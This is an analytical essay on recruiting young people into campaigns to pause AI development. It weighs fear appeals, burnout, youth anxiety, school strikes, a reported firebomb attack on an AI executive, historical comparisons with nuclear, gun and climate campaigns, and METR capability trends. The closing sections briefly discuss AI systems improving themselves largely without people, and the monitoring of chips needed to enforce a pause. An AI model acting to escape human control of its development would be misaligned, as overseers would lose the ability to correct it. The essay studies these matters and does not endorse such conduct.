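Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals had about twice the effect when they recommended something people do once, such as getting vaccinated, as when they recommended something people must keep doing, such as exercising (effect sizes of 0.43 and 0.21). The one-time actions may also have been easier in other ways. Even so, a campaign should expect fear to be better at getting people to attend a march than at keeping them active on a committee.

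The effect of a single message can also wear off quickly. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their participants again about two months later, those who had read the gloomy statement were no more likely than the others to want politicians to intervene. They had read only a few paragraphs, and there had been an American presidential election in between. A campaign can repeat its warning, but people get used to warnings, and they may stop trusting a group that predicts disaster every month when none happens.

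People who stay may burn out. Cher Weixia Chen and Paul Gorski (2015) interviewed 22 American human rights and social justice activists about burnout. The activists described the strain of constantly thinking about the suffering they wanted to end, organizations in which people felt guilty about resting, and conflict with fellow activists that made things worse. The interviews cannot show how common burnout is or how many people in the same conditions were fine, but they suggest that an organization can cause burnout through the way it treats its members, whatever first brought them in.

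This could be a particular problem for campaigns about extinction. A volunteer who believes that everyone might die by the end of the decade will find it hard to justify a weekend off. They may do extraordinary work for six months and then leave, exhausted. A group that treats every week as an emergency will probably also lose students when they have exams in May.

Relationships and responsibility seem to keep people better than fear does. Hahrie Han's *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014) compares local chapters with many active volunteers to chapters with few, in two American associations. Besides asking people for easy one-off tasks, the successful chapters got to know new members, put them to work together and gave them real decisions to make. In later field experiments, Han found that people were more likely to sign petitions, recruit others and come to meetings when an organization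 approached them more personally. Her results agree with McAdam's findings on Freedom Summer. Sunrise's trouble finding recruits after the Los Angeles fires also suggests that a frightening event is not enough to bring people in.

PauseAI has started doing this kind of work. In June 2025 it brought about 60 volunteers from around the world to London and trained them as organizers, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. The German group went home with "renewed purpose" and organized a petition that 150 professors signed. This account is PauseAI UK's own, and it does not include how many of the 60 were still active a year later.

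The whole movement has had little money for training. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* puts PauseAI's total resources since 2023 at $600,000, across more than 15 countries. If those 60 volunteers had shared out 20,000 new sign-ups in September 2026, each would have had more than 300 people to look after, which is too many to get to know before the fear wears off, even if a volunteer could email them all.

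## Risks to young recruits and to the campaigns themselves

Fear of AI has already led a few students to leave university, and prosecutors say that a 20-year-old who feared it tried to kill the head of OpenAI. Most young people who worry about AI will do nothing so drastic, but some will lose sleep, and a campaign that sends them frightening messages is partly responsible. A campaign can also harm itself if it predicts a disaster by a certain date and none occurs, or if the public decides that adults are using children to shield themselves from criticism.

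### Distress about the climate, nuclear war and AI

The best-known survey of young people's distress about a global threat is from 2021, when Caroline Hickman and colleagues asked 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries how they felt about climate change. *Children's Coping in Disasters* reports that 84% were worried. *Hope and Fear* reports that 59% were very or extremely worried, 75% found the future frightening, and 45% believed their feelings about the climate were harming their daily lives.

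The 45% figure matters most for health, but it reflects respondents' own judgment of harm and does not count people who are ill. Avaaz, a campaigning network, paid for the research, and a single survey cannot show whether respondents would have been anxious anyway. However, *Children and youth in the climate crisis* cites a survey in which 57% of child and adolescent psychiatrists said they had seen young people distressed about the environment.

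*Estimating the impacts of climate distress amongst an Australian youth population* found milder distress. Of the young people surveyed, 91% worried about the effects of climate change, but they felt "concerned" most strongly and "depressed" least. Their average distress hardly changed over a year. *Scoping review* found that researchers often define climate anxiety, worry and distress inconsistently, which may partly explain why the two surveys differ.

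In the 1980s, psychiatrists argued over similar evidence about nuclear war. William Beardslee and John Mack surveyed about 1,100 American pupils and reported that many doubted they had a future. In a national survey of high school seniors, the share who often worried about nuclear war rose from about 7% in the mid-1970s to about 30% in 1982.

Critics replied that Beardslee and Mack had not chosen their pupils at random, and that a questionnaire about nuclear weapons encourages people to say they worry about them. In *Terrorizing Children* (1985), Joseph Adelson and Chester Finn accused adults who opposed the arms race of frightening children. The child psychiatrist Robert Coles, in *The Moral Life of Children* (1986), found the fear mostly among children of well-off parents who were active in the movement, while poorer children had more immediate worries. If Coles was right, some campaigners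 had passed on to children the fear they were studying.

In a later Finnish study, Kari Poikolainen and colleagues (2004) followed adolescents for five years, starting around the time of the 1991 Gulf War. Those who had often feared nuclear war had roughly twice the odds of developing a common mental disorder, such as depression. Anxious teenagers fear many things, so the fear may have been an early symptom rather than a cause. Either way, a campaign that attracts the most frightened teenagers should expect an unusually high number of them to have or develop such disorders.

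The evidence on AI is much thinner. Coleman (2026), in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, reports that therapists are seeing more people anxious about AI, and that one Silicon Valley therapist hears about it even from clients outside the technology industry. These are impressions, and they are not specific to young people. Thriveworks reports in its *Survey* (2026) that one in four Americans feels anxious about AI, but the company sells therapy and so has a commercial interest in the finding.

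### Whether taking part helps

Sarah Schwartz's survey fits the campaigners' claim that action eases this kind of anxiety. So does a small experiment by Malte Klar and Tim Kasser (2009), who had some American undergraduates write to their college dining service about the ethics of its food and others about its taste. Those who wrote about ethics felt slightly more energetic afterwards. But writing about cafeteria food is a very mild form of activism, and the students weren't campaigning against a threat to anyone's survival.

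Studies over longer periods are less encouraging. Parissa Ballard and colleagues (2019) used data on more than 9,000 young Americans followed into adulthood. Those who had voted or volunteered had better mental health years later than similar people who had not. People who had taken part in activism had no such advantage, and they took more risks with their health.

Activism may add to distress, because activists spend so much time with bad news. In the interviews for *Understanding youths’ concerns about climate change*, young people who saw themselves as activists seemed more likely to describe symptoms of anxiety, often after a moment when the crisis became real to them. One 16-year-old remembered believing in middle school that she would die within a few years unless she went vegan. No scientist had predicted this, and an adult who knew what she believed could have corrected her.

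If action helps people by giving them a sense of control, the benefit may depend on seeing some progress. In the Australian study, 71.5% of respondents doubted that anything they did was helping to limit climate change. A campaign for a pause could easily go years without a win, so it should not promise recruits that taking part will make them feel better, though it can honestly offer them company.

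### Leaving school because of a forecast

Jurkovic (2026), in *What I might do if I were a high-schooler in 2027*, suggests an indefinite school strike to demand an AI pause. The striker would sit outside a government building during school hours, hand out flyers and talk to passers-by, and would give up games and phone scrolling to avoid looking like a lazy teenager. Jurkovic, who works on reducing AI risks, argues that superhuman AI may arrive within a few years and that an education would then have little purpose, because the AI might kill everyone if it goes wrong or do every job if it goes right.

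By Lohmann's reasoning, such a strike would be a far stronger signal than missing a lecture, because the pupil would sacrifice so much more. But the pupil would make that sacrifice even if nobody noticed. One teenager's strike affects policy only if thousands copy it, which has happened with Greta Thunberg's and very few others. Thunberg also missed far less school by striking on Fridays than she would have in an indefinite strike, and she finished school in 2023.

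The argument about education leaves out a third possibility, that AI develops more slowly and employers still want qualifications. Jurkovic raises this later in the post, warning that "timelines might be long after all", and advises strikers to consider the effect on their education and talk to their parents beforehand. Jurkovic describes the strike as just the first idea that came to mind and suggests timed walkouts by a whole class as an alternative.

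An exaggerated forecast about AI could lead a pupil to leave school, a decision that is hard to undo. In a hypothetical case, a 16-year-old believes there is a 60% chance that AI will soon make qualifications worthless. Staying in school for two more years would then have a 60% chance of wasting those years, and leaving would have a 40% chance of leaving the pupil without a diploma they need. Ignoring any effect on policy, leaving makes sense only if wasting two years is at least two-thirds as bad as lacking a needed diploma (0.4 ÷ 0.6), and few people would think it is. If a campaigner persuades the pupil that the chance is 90%, the wasted years need to be only one-ninth as bad (0.1 ÷ 0.9).

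A walkout by a whole class is likely to harm pupils' learning less than a strike by one pupil. The economist Joshua Goodman (2014) used snowfall in Massachusetts to compare individual absences with school closures. He found that individual absences lowered pupils' mathematics results but closures did not. He attributes the difference to teachers being able to postpone a lesson for everybody but not easily repeat it for one absentee.

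Some university students have already acted on forecasts that dangerous AI could arrive soon. In 2025 Forbes reported that Alice Blair had left MIT, partly because she feared she might not live to graduate, and had gone to work for an AI safety nonprofit. PauseAI's Laiba Rehman paused a degree, and Benjamin Schmidt gave up a doctorate. All three were adults, and a paused degree is easy to resume. Nate Soares told The Atlantic that year that he had stopped saving for retirement because the world might not be around. A 19-year-old who did the same with college savings would have much less time and income to recover if the forecast were wrong.

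People who fully believe a dated prediction can make choices that look absurd a month later. In 2011 the American preacher Harold Camping predicted that the Last Judgement would begin on 21 May. Shortly before, Ned Augenblick and other economists offered his followers a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum, up to $500, after that date. Nearly all took the $5. AI forecasts rest on far better evidence than Camping's did, but anyone equally certain of one would have the same reason to spend everything now.

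Ordinary activism does not seem to damage careers. The activists in Ballard's data later got more education and earned more than similar people who had not taken part. More intense commitment may do harm. McAdam found that Freedom Summer applicants who went to Mississippi later earned less than those who withdrew, and fewer of them were married. Many of the volunteers would probably say it was worth it, but they were old enough to make that decision.

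### Threats and an attack

Two serious incidents in 2025 and 2026 involved people with some connection to AI protest groups. In November 2025, OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that a 27-year-old man had threatened to murder people at its offices. According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), he had co-founded Stop AI, a small group that breaks the law in nonviolent protests against AI companies. PauseAI's American branch had earlier expelled him and his co-founder for wanting to use illegal tactics. Shortly before this, he allegedly assaulted one of Stop AI's leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. Stop AI says it removed him in 2025. He was still missing in April 2026.

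On 10 April 2026, someone attacked the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a firebomb. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards. Federal prosecutors allege that he had come to kill Altman and was carrying a document calling for the killing of AI executives and investors (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that Moreno-Gama had been writing since January about his fear that AI would cause human extinction.

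These are allegations. Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in state court to attempted murder and attempted arson (Newsday, 2026), and he also faces federal charges. His lawyer said in July that he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). It is also not certain that he acted alone. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout, but the call is weak evidence of a plot.

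His ties to the campaigns were weak. PauseAI says in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he joined its public online forum about two years earlier, posted 34 messages, and never attended an event or held any role. Moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. He also joined Stop AI's forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says he stopped posting there after someone told him it would. PauseAI, Stop AI, and the Future of Life Institute all condemned the attack.

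Other incidents that spring had different or unknown motives. On 6 April someone fired 13 bullets at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and investigators reportedly found a note reading "No Data Centers". Two days after the attack on Altman's home, shots were fired nearby. The suspects were 25 and 23, and OpenAI called the shooting unrelated. In *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) found police records of several threats against Anthropic and OpenAI employees. One man allegedly threatened the children of Anthropic's staff, but his grievance was a supposed theft. The Counter Extremism Project cautions in *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* that the Indianapolis shooting and the attack on Altman's home do not by themselves establish a unified movement.

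The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that San Francisco's district attorney blamed "incendiary rhetoric" about AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticized these groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalize "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose" even when nobody calls for violence. PauseAI responds that without peaceful groups, more desperate people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. A leader of Stop AI similarly said that organizing gives people something to do other than violence.

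Neither side has much evidence. Many thousands of people have heard the same warnings without attacking anyone, and a psychotic person can build a delusion around almost any subject. But the case does not do much to support PauseAI's argument either. Both groups told him that violence was unacceptable, and there is no sign that anyone in either group knew him well enough to notice that he was becoming ill. An angry person may find people who listen to him in a forum that is open to anyone, but still not form close friendships there.

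Campaigners who say that everyone may soon die should expect a few listeners to conclude that anything is justified. They can reply that hurting one executive would not stop training at that company or its rivals, that the forecast might be wrong, and that an attack would lose the movement public support and put peaceful members under suspicion. American police were already watching for extremism linked to anti-AI movements by May, according to a Wired report summarized in OECD's *US Law Enforcement Warns of Potential Anti-Tech Extremism Linked to AI* (2026). Lubrano, who studies anti-technology violence at the University of Bath, warns in *A Silent Escalation* (2026) that treating peaceful critics as a security threat would strengthen the most radical ones. Lubrano also notes that nobody has compiled a full global record of anti-technology attacks, so it is hard to say how fast they are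 increasing.

### When the date passes

In June 2018, two months before her first strike, Thunberg tweeted an article with a warning that climate change would wipe out humanity unless people stopped using fossil fuels within five years. She meant a deadline for action, after which disaster would become unavoidable. In 2023 her critics circulated the post as a failed prediction that humanity would be gone by then. Scientists' forecasts had not changed, but the mockery was easier to understand than the explanation, which took a paragraph.

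AI campaigners face the same problem with shorter deadlines. Suppose that a campaign says there is a 90% chance of catastrophe by 2030, while a sceptic says 1%. A listener who starts out thinking that either is equally likely to be right should, if 2030 passes safely, believe the campaign with probability:

(0.5 × 0.10) ÷ (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 9%

If the campaign had said 10%, the listener's trust would barely fall:

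(0.5 × 0.90) ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 48%

Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade could remain credible if the decade passes safely. So could Jacob Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of this decade, if people remember the word "could", which leaflets and headlines tend to drop. If a campaign did prevent a disaster, it would look much as if its warning had been wrong. Campaigners who believe the chance is 90% should say so, but they have to accept that they will lose most of their credibility if nothing happens.

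### Adults behind the children

In February 2019, children and teenagers working with the Sunrise Movement asked Senator Dianne Feinstein of California to support the Green New Deal. She told them that she had been doing this for thirty years and knew what she was doing. A video of the exchange embarrassed Feinstein, but some commentators accused the adults involved of using children as props.

Opponents also investigate who funds young campaigners. In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers sent Encode a subpoena that asked, among other things, whether Elon Musk was funding it. Encode said he was not. The subpoena would have been much more frightening to a group of 15-year-olds than to Encode's staff, who were adults and had a lawyer.

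The strongest case against keeping children out of politics is Birmingham, Alabama, in May 1963. Civil rights organizers had too few adults who could risk going to jail, so they sent more than a thousand school pupils to march against segregation. Police arrested hundreds and turned dogs and fire hoses on others. Malcolm X and Attorney General Robert Kennedy objected to putting children in danger. Within about a week, the city's business leaders agreed to start desegregating, and President Kennedy proposed a civil rights bill the next month. The school board tried to expel or suspend the marchers, but a federal judge stopped it.

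Few people now think those organizers were wrong, but the pupils in Birmingham knew segregation from their own lives and could judge whether protesting it was worth a night in jail. A 14-year-old who fears superintelligence has to rely on what adults say about it, so adults can more easily mislead them, even unintentionally. Teenagers who complain about chatbots in their classrooms, or fake nude images of themselves, are more like the Birmingham pupils.

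### What a duty of care could require

*Children and youth in the climate crisis* notes that the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child supports children's right to know about issues that affect their future and to take part in addressing them. A campaign should therefore not exclude minors from all its activities, but it should decide what it will not ask of them. Researchers have tested only some of the obvious precautions.

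Organizers could give recruits accurate probabilities, including the low estimates, and say who made them. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that adding a numerical range to a statistic, such as an unemployment figure, only slightly reduced people's trust in it. They did not test forecasts of extinction or study teenagers, but their work is the best available evidence that campaigners, who may fear losing trust, can admit uncertainty without losing much.

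Telling parents is a sensible precaution, but it has not been tested. A group could require a parent's agreement before anyone under 16 joins a protest, and at least encourage older teenagers to tell their parents. Some parents will refuse, and a few teenagers have good reasons not to ask. Teenagers in either situation can still write to a legislator or attend a public talk.

Organizers should not press pupils to miss exams. Goodman's study also indirectly supports avoiding long individual absences and treating an occasional whole-class walkout as low-risk. A Saturday march avoids missed school but would be a weaker signal.

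Every group that recruits minors needs somebody who can recognize serious distress and knows where to send a young person for help. Professionals may need training too. In *‘There’s no helpline’*, counsellors described climate change as "an unknown land". Mental health first aid courses teach volunteers more about mental illness, but a 2023 Cochrane review found too little good evidence to tell whether the courses improve the health of the people around them. *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents* describes a randomized trial of a brief video on climate change, so researchers can test such measures. A group could afford to show every recruit a video, but it would still need someone to notice signs of distress, such as a recruit who has stopped eating.

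Making it easy for recruits to leave hasn't been tested in a trial either, but it takes almost no money or effort. Organizers can tell recruits on the first day that they may leave at any time, avoid suggesting that lives depend on their staying, and check on anyone who suddenly disappears. Teenagers would probably find it harder than adults to resist the guilt that activists described in Chen and Gorski's study.

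PauseAI could not provide all this for thousands of schoolchildren on its present budget. It could recruit university students first, as the October walkout mostly did, and wait to recruit in schools until it has enough trained adults.

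## Which lessons carry over to a campaign to pause AI

A campaign could recruit young people responsibly and still fail to get a law passed. In the nuclear, gun and climate cases, rules lasted where they were costly to undo or their opponents lacked the votes to repeal them. A pause on AI would start with neither protection. It would regulate fewer companies than most climate laws do, but campaigners might have much less time.

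The table compares the three histories with AI. The time to a binding rule runs from the start of each campaign or, for guns, from the Parkland shooting.

| Condition | Nuclear | Guns | Climate | AI pause, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Fallout in milk and teeth; Fukushima. The Freeze had only the fear of war | Parkland, then Buffalo and Uvalde | Fires and floods, but no single disaster behind the main laws | Job losses and hacking by AI agents, but no disaster that people trace to a training run |
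| Specific demand with a ready bill | Test ban: yes, after years of talks. Freeze: a nonbinding resolution | Yes, copied from other states or from handgun rules | Yes in Brussels and Berlin. The Green New Deal was a nonbinding resolution | Sanders and Casar's bill, with a disputed scope |
| Allies in office | Kennedy for the test ban; many in Congress, but not Reagan, for the Freeze; the German Greens | Florida's Republican leaders after the shooting; Democrats in other states | Greens and Social Democrats in Europe; a bare majority in the US Senate | A few sponsors in Congress; a hostile president until January 2029 |
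| Older partner organizations | Churches, unions and peace groups | Brady, Giffords, Moms Demand Action | Greenpeace, Environmental Action Germany, unions | National Nurses United, Public Citizen, climate groups |
| Opponent's strength | Governments and armed forces; power companies | The NRA, weaker in Florida's legislature than in court | Fossil fuel companies, carmakers, the Republican Party | Some of the world's richest companies, though they disagree about regulation |
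| Need for foreign agreement | Yes for weapons, no for German reactors | No | No for national laws | No for a short American pause, yes for a lasting one |
| Time to a binding rule | Test ban: 6 years. German reactors: 27 years. Freeze: never | Florida: 23 days. Congress: over 4 years | Germany: 16 months. EU: about 3 years. US: 4 years | None after more than 3 years |
| Lock-in | Very strong once workers dismantled the reactors | Florida's Senate blocks repeal, but courts can strike laws down | Weak for unclaimed tax credits and yearly limits, stronger for distant targets | Very little in a bare pause, more in a licensing agency |

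### What the lasting rules had, and what the others lacked

Crowd size explains little about whether a protest changes policy. The nuclear freeze campaign filled Central Park but didn't win a freeze, while Florida tightened its gun laws after a few busloads of students went to the state capital.

Experienced people helped secure or defend every rule that lasted. Norman Cousins carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev, Brady's lawyers defended Florida's age limit, and an environmental group founded in 1975 went to court over the German climate law. Officials also had a text they could adopt quickly, and someone in power wanted to adopt it.

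But several of the efforts that faded also had partners, a ready bill and allies in office. The Freeze had churches, unions and sponsors in both parties. The American climate law of 2022 had the support of a president and of industries that stood to gain. These advantages seem to help a campaign win a rule, but they don't explain why the rule survives.

Whether a policy survived depended more on what opponents had to do to reverse it. Nobody can restart a dismantled reactor, and Florida's senators would have had to vote against a law named after a school where children had died. Republicans in Congress only had to cancel tax credits that nobody had claimed yet. Distant climate targets survived because they require little of anyone now in office.

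Visible harm mostly affected speed. Florida and Germany both acted within months of a disaster, while the Freeze never had one to point to.

Early support from politicians can also hurt a campaign. According to Truthout, some politicians were too eager to adopt the Freeze and took it to Congress before the public had fully mobilized, which gave opponents time to write rival resolutions and amendments to weaken it. Sanders and Casar's bill also came before the student walkout, so AI campaigners could face the same problem.

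### Famous movements are a biased sample

People remember these movements because they were large or because they won something. Suppose 100 campaigns try to stop a technology and ten succeed. If historians write about eight of the winners and only four of the 90 losers, a reader will see eight successes in 12 campaigns, a rate of 67%, when the true rate is 10%.

The table could mislead in the same way. Every lasting rule in it had experienced partners behind it, but dozens of failed campaigns that nobody studied may have had them too. Gethin and Pons largely avoided this problem by including forgettable protests as well, and their results were mostly null.

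The bias is easy to see in the most direct attempt to draw lessons for AI. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, chose technologies whose developers and dangers resembled those of AI, and set aside cases in which protest had not played a significant part. For each case, Harrison estimated how many percentage points protest had added to the probability of the outcome:

- Britain's emissions policy in 2019: 40 to 70
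- Reagan's move towards the Freeze's position: 20 to 40
- Germany's nuclear exit: 10 to 30
- the nuclear treaties that followed the Freeze: 5 to 15

Harrison spent only a few hours on each case and had taken part in AI protests, so these estimates are informed guesses, and their ranking is more useful than the exact figures. Protest seems to have done more to change one government's policy than to produce a treaty, which is consistent with Knopf's finding that campaigners have little influence over the terms once negotiations begin.

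Harrison also includes some less famous cases. In 1989 a movement in Soviet Kazakhstan, led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov, forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests planned for that year, and the test site closed two years later. In the late 1990s, European campaigners won an unofficial moratorium on new genetically modified crops without enormous marches or a disaster caused by the crops, partly because a few national governments could block approvals for the whole European Union. So a campaign can sometimes succeed without a catastrophe or a huge crowd if it can find a few sympathetic officials with the power to block what it opposes.

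### Few companies to regulate, and some of their staff agree

A pause would bind a handful of companies, while climate laws affect almost everyone who drives or heats a home. Few companies can train an advanced model because it takes thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity. The chip industry is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A government could find most large training sites by tracking chip sales, much as inspectors track uranium. This concentration is probably the best reason to think a pause is feasible, although it will matter less if developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer chips.

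Some of the people who would have to obey a pause also want one to be possible. Oil companies rarely ask for limits on drilling, but *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* points out that Anthropic has publicly supported having a way "to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced AI. Worried insiders make warnings more believable, and they could tell a regulator where a company might hide a training run. Many of them keep building AI anyway because they think a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead. Anthropic's recent stock market listing has probably also given its worried employees more money to lose.

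Wide public support influences policy less than campaigners hope. Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012) reports that the United Nations passed two resolutions for a verifiable nuclear freeze by overwhelming margins in December 1982. Most Americans also supported a freeze, but the superpowers did not adopt one. AI regulation has support from both parties in Congress, where Representative Don Beyer led a bipartisan push for urgent rules in September 2026 (Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* (2026)). But most voters prefer safety standards to a ban when they have to choose, and most of these legislators probably do too.

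### Money, China and a pause that has to be renewed

*No AI money in politics*, an Action Network petition against the industry's super PAC network, Leading the Future, puts the network's funds at $200 million, more than 300 times what PauseAI had received in its first three years. The midterms showed that this money does not reliably win elections. The larger obstacle may be the number of people who benefit from continued AI development, including shareholders, builders of data centres and businesses that have reorganized their work around AI. Patashnik expects groups with such a stake in a reform to protect it after it passes, but in this case the groups already exist and most of them would oppose a pause.

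Rivalry with China makes a long pause even harder. Florida could raise its age limit without another state's permission, but if American companies had to pause, their foreign competitors would continue. PauseAI responds that calling the race unstoppable is partly self-fulfilling. It notes that a Communist Party plenum called for AI safety oversight in 2024, and that China's AI safety framework added loss of control to its list of risks in 2025. PauseAI also reports that Beijing is preparing a $295 billion plan for data centres, and concedes that PauseAI itself has no organized presence in Asia.

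The nuclear treaties suggest that campaigners do not need a mass movement in the rival country. Soviet citizens could not march freely against their own country's missiles, but the Soviet Union still removed them under a treaty. However, that treaty depended on Gorbachev, who had his own reasons to sign. American protests cannot produce a Chinese leader who wants to pause AI, though they could push an American president to propose a pause and find out whether China would agree.

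People would also have to agree that AI poses a danger that needs to be stopped. Specialists disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is and how it would happen. A laboratory accident might only give them more to argue about, as the Three Mile Island accident did.

Checking compliance with a pause would be harder than finding the data centres. Satellite images can show a data centre and its power lines, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. Governments could close all the largest data centres, much as the INF Treaty banned a whole class of missile, but people would lose the chatbots they use every day. A pause that lets companies keep selling current models therefore needs on-site inspectors or reliable monitoring of the chips.

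A pause needs continual defence, because a company could resume training within days of repeal. History offers less help with this problem than with the others. Germany's yearly climate limits needed the same kind of defence and did not get it.

The American moratorium on nuclear testing is a hopeful exception. Congress passed it in 1992, later presidents extended it, and the United States went more than thirty years without a test explosion. The weapons laboratories received billions of dollars for computer simulations and experiments that replaced the tests, and the armed forces kept the weapons they already had. A pause on AI might last longer if it paid developers for safety research and let them go on selling existing models. Neither measure would fully compensate a company whose investors expect it to build something much more powerful.

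### The argument over a mass movement

PauseAI argues that expert lobbying has stalled because politicians who accept the experts' argument still have no reason to act. At its conference in Brussels in February 2026, the Belgian Green MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with the group but asked for more public support. PauseAI thinks experts should write the proposals and brief legislators while a movement supplies voters who will remember the issue. It also thinks a movement needs one clear demand and cannot rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options".

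*Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* lists five conditions for an international pause: a visible public mandate, agreement among elites, political will in several major powers, a technical framework, and the capacity to turn a sudden event into action. PauseAI says it can help mainly with the mandate, the political will and the response to events. The list fits the histories fairly well, but its only provision for sustaining a pause is a standing body to enforce the treaty.

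PauseAI also notes that governments agreed to restrict human cloning without a strong political constituency behind them, which counts against its argument. It replies that companies and governments have much stronger incentives to continue with AI. That is true, but it narrows the argument. Small expert groups may be enough for rules the industry can accept, as Encode's laws suggest, and a mass movement would matter most for rules the industry would fight.

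People who prefer expert lobbying think protest wastes effort. In the online discussion *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* (2024), one critic wanted activists to draft bills such as California's SB 1047, lobby for safety standards and train researchers who study the inner workings of models. The critic also thought a pause makes sense only to people who think extinction is extremely likely and see no other way to prevent it. Greg Colbourn, who supports a pause, replied that the critic's view assumes researchers can solve the problem of controlling AI, and do so in time.

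The critic overstates the second point. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% could reasonably accept a few years' delay to reduce that risk, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. The first point is better, because a small movement has to choose how to spend its time. Expert advocacy is better funded, though. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, describes a single campaign to win over Republicans that will cost 25 times as much as PauseAI raised worldwide in three years, so an extra volunteer or an extra $100,000 may make more difference to the movement than to the lobbyists.

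*Explaining the Joke*, an essay by a supporter of a pause, considers another objection, that demanding a pause too early uses up political capital campaigners will need later. The histories only weakly support this objection. The Senate rejected the freeze in 1983, and the INF Treaty followed four years later. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed a weaker law within a year. A failed bill can make the next one look moderate or give officials time to prepare. But after background checks on gun buyers failed in the Senate in 2013, Congress took nine years to pass a smaller law.

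Companies or politicians could also use a mass movement for their own ends. Companies might support a regulator that licenses them and shuts out their smaller competitors, and a politician might turn anger about AI against foreigners or immigrants. PauseAI tries to keep from drifting from its aims with a charter and a brand licence that it can withdraw from chapters. These rules don't bind the much larger number of people who dislike AI for other reasons.

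A third group objects to the subject of the warnings. An essay in Flux calls catastrophe from AI unlikely. It suggests that one reason people who profit from AI warn of it is that drawing attention to a hypothetical threat requires less sacrifice from them than dealing with the harm their products already do.

Three online experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, with more than 10,000 people, count against the reasonable suspicion that extinction talk distracts the public. But they measured readers' worries, not how legislators divide their time. Congress passes few technology laws, so a long fight over a pause could still delay a law on discrimination or surveillance. So far, rules on chatbots and fake nude images have passed more easily than limits on training, so any crowding out of such rules has not been severe.

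Some people who care most about jobs and corporate power also want a mass movement. Common Dreams' *Wanted* (2026) calls for one against "the AI oligarchs". A pause campaign could march with them, as participants in the October walkout did, though such coalitions split easily.

### Ten doublings before 2030

Irreplaceable proposes passing a law in the first hundred days of a new presidency in 2029, after two years of coalition-building and campaigning. This schedule suits the political calendar, because President Trump can veto bills until January 2029, but AI may change too quickly for it to work.

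METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Irreplaceable's deadline of 1 January 2030 was then a little over 37 months away:

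37.4 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 10.4 doublings

Ten doublings would multiply the horizon by 1,024. The best public models could already do tasks of up to 27 hours, so on this trend they would reach about 27,600 hours by the deadline, or nearly 14 years of full-time work. Seven of the ten doublings would come before the next president took office.

This is an extrapolation, and trends like this one can break, but its rate looks fairly solid for the period already measured. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would mean nine to 12 doublings by 2030. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, but that is only about four months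 of progress at METR's rate.

However, equal multiples of task length are not always equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that models went from three-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. The best models have already passed that easier stretch, so the finding applies more to their past progress than to the next ten doublings.

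A bigger doubt is whether the tests resemble real work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares estimates of how long a task models can complete 80% of the time. For the same models, the estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times as long as those based on OpenAI's data on work inside the company.

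A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's rate. With that gap alone, AI would reach each level in real work 18 months later than the chart implies, and Irreplaceable's deadline would still look late. But Naam also finds that the horizon for real work is growing much more slowly. If it doubled only every 7.2 months, it would double five times by 2030 instead of ten, growing about 32-fold.

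Other people think 2030 is far too late. A METR report on Anthropic, summarized in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to three times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems largely without people, less than a year away. Irreplaceable would still be forming its coalition by then.

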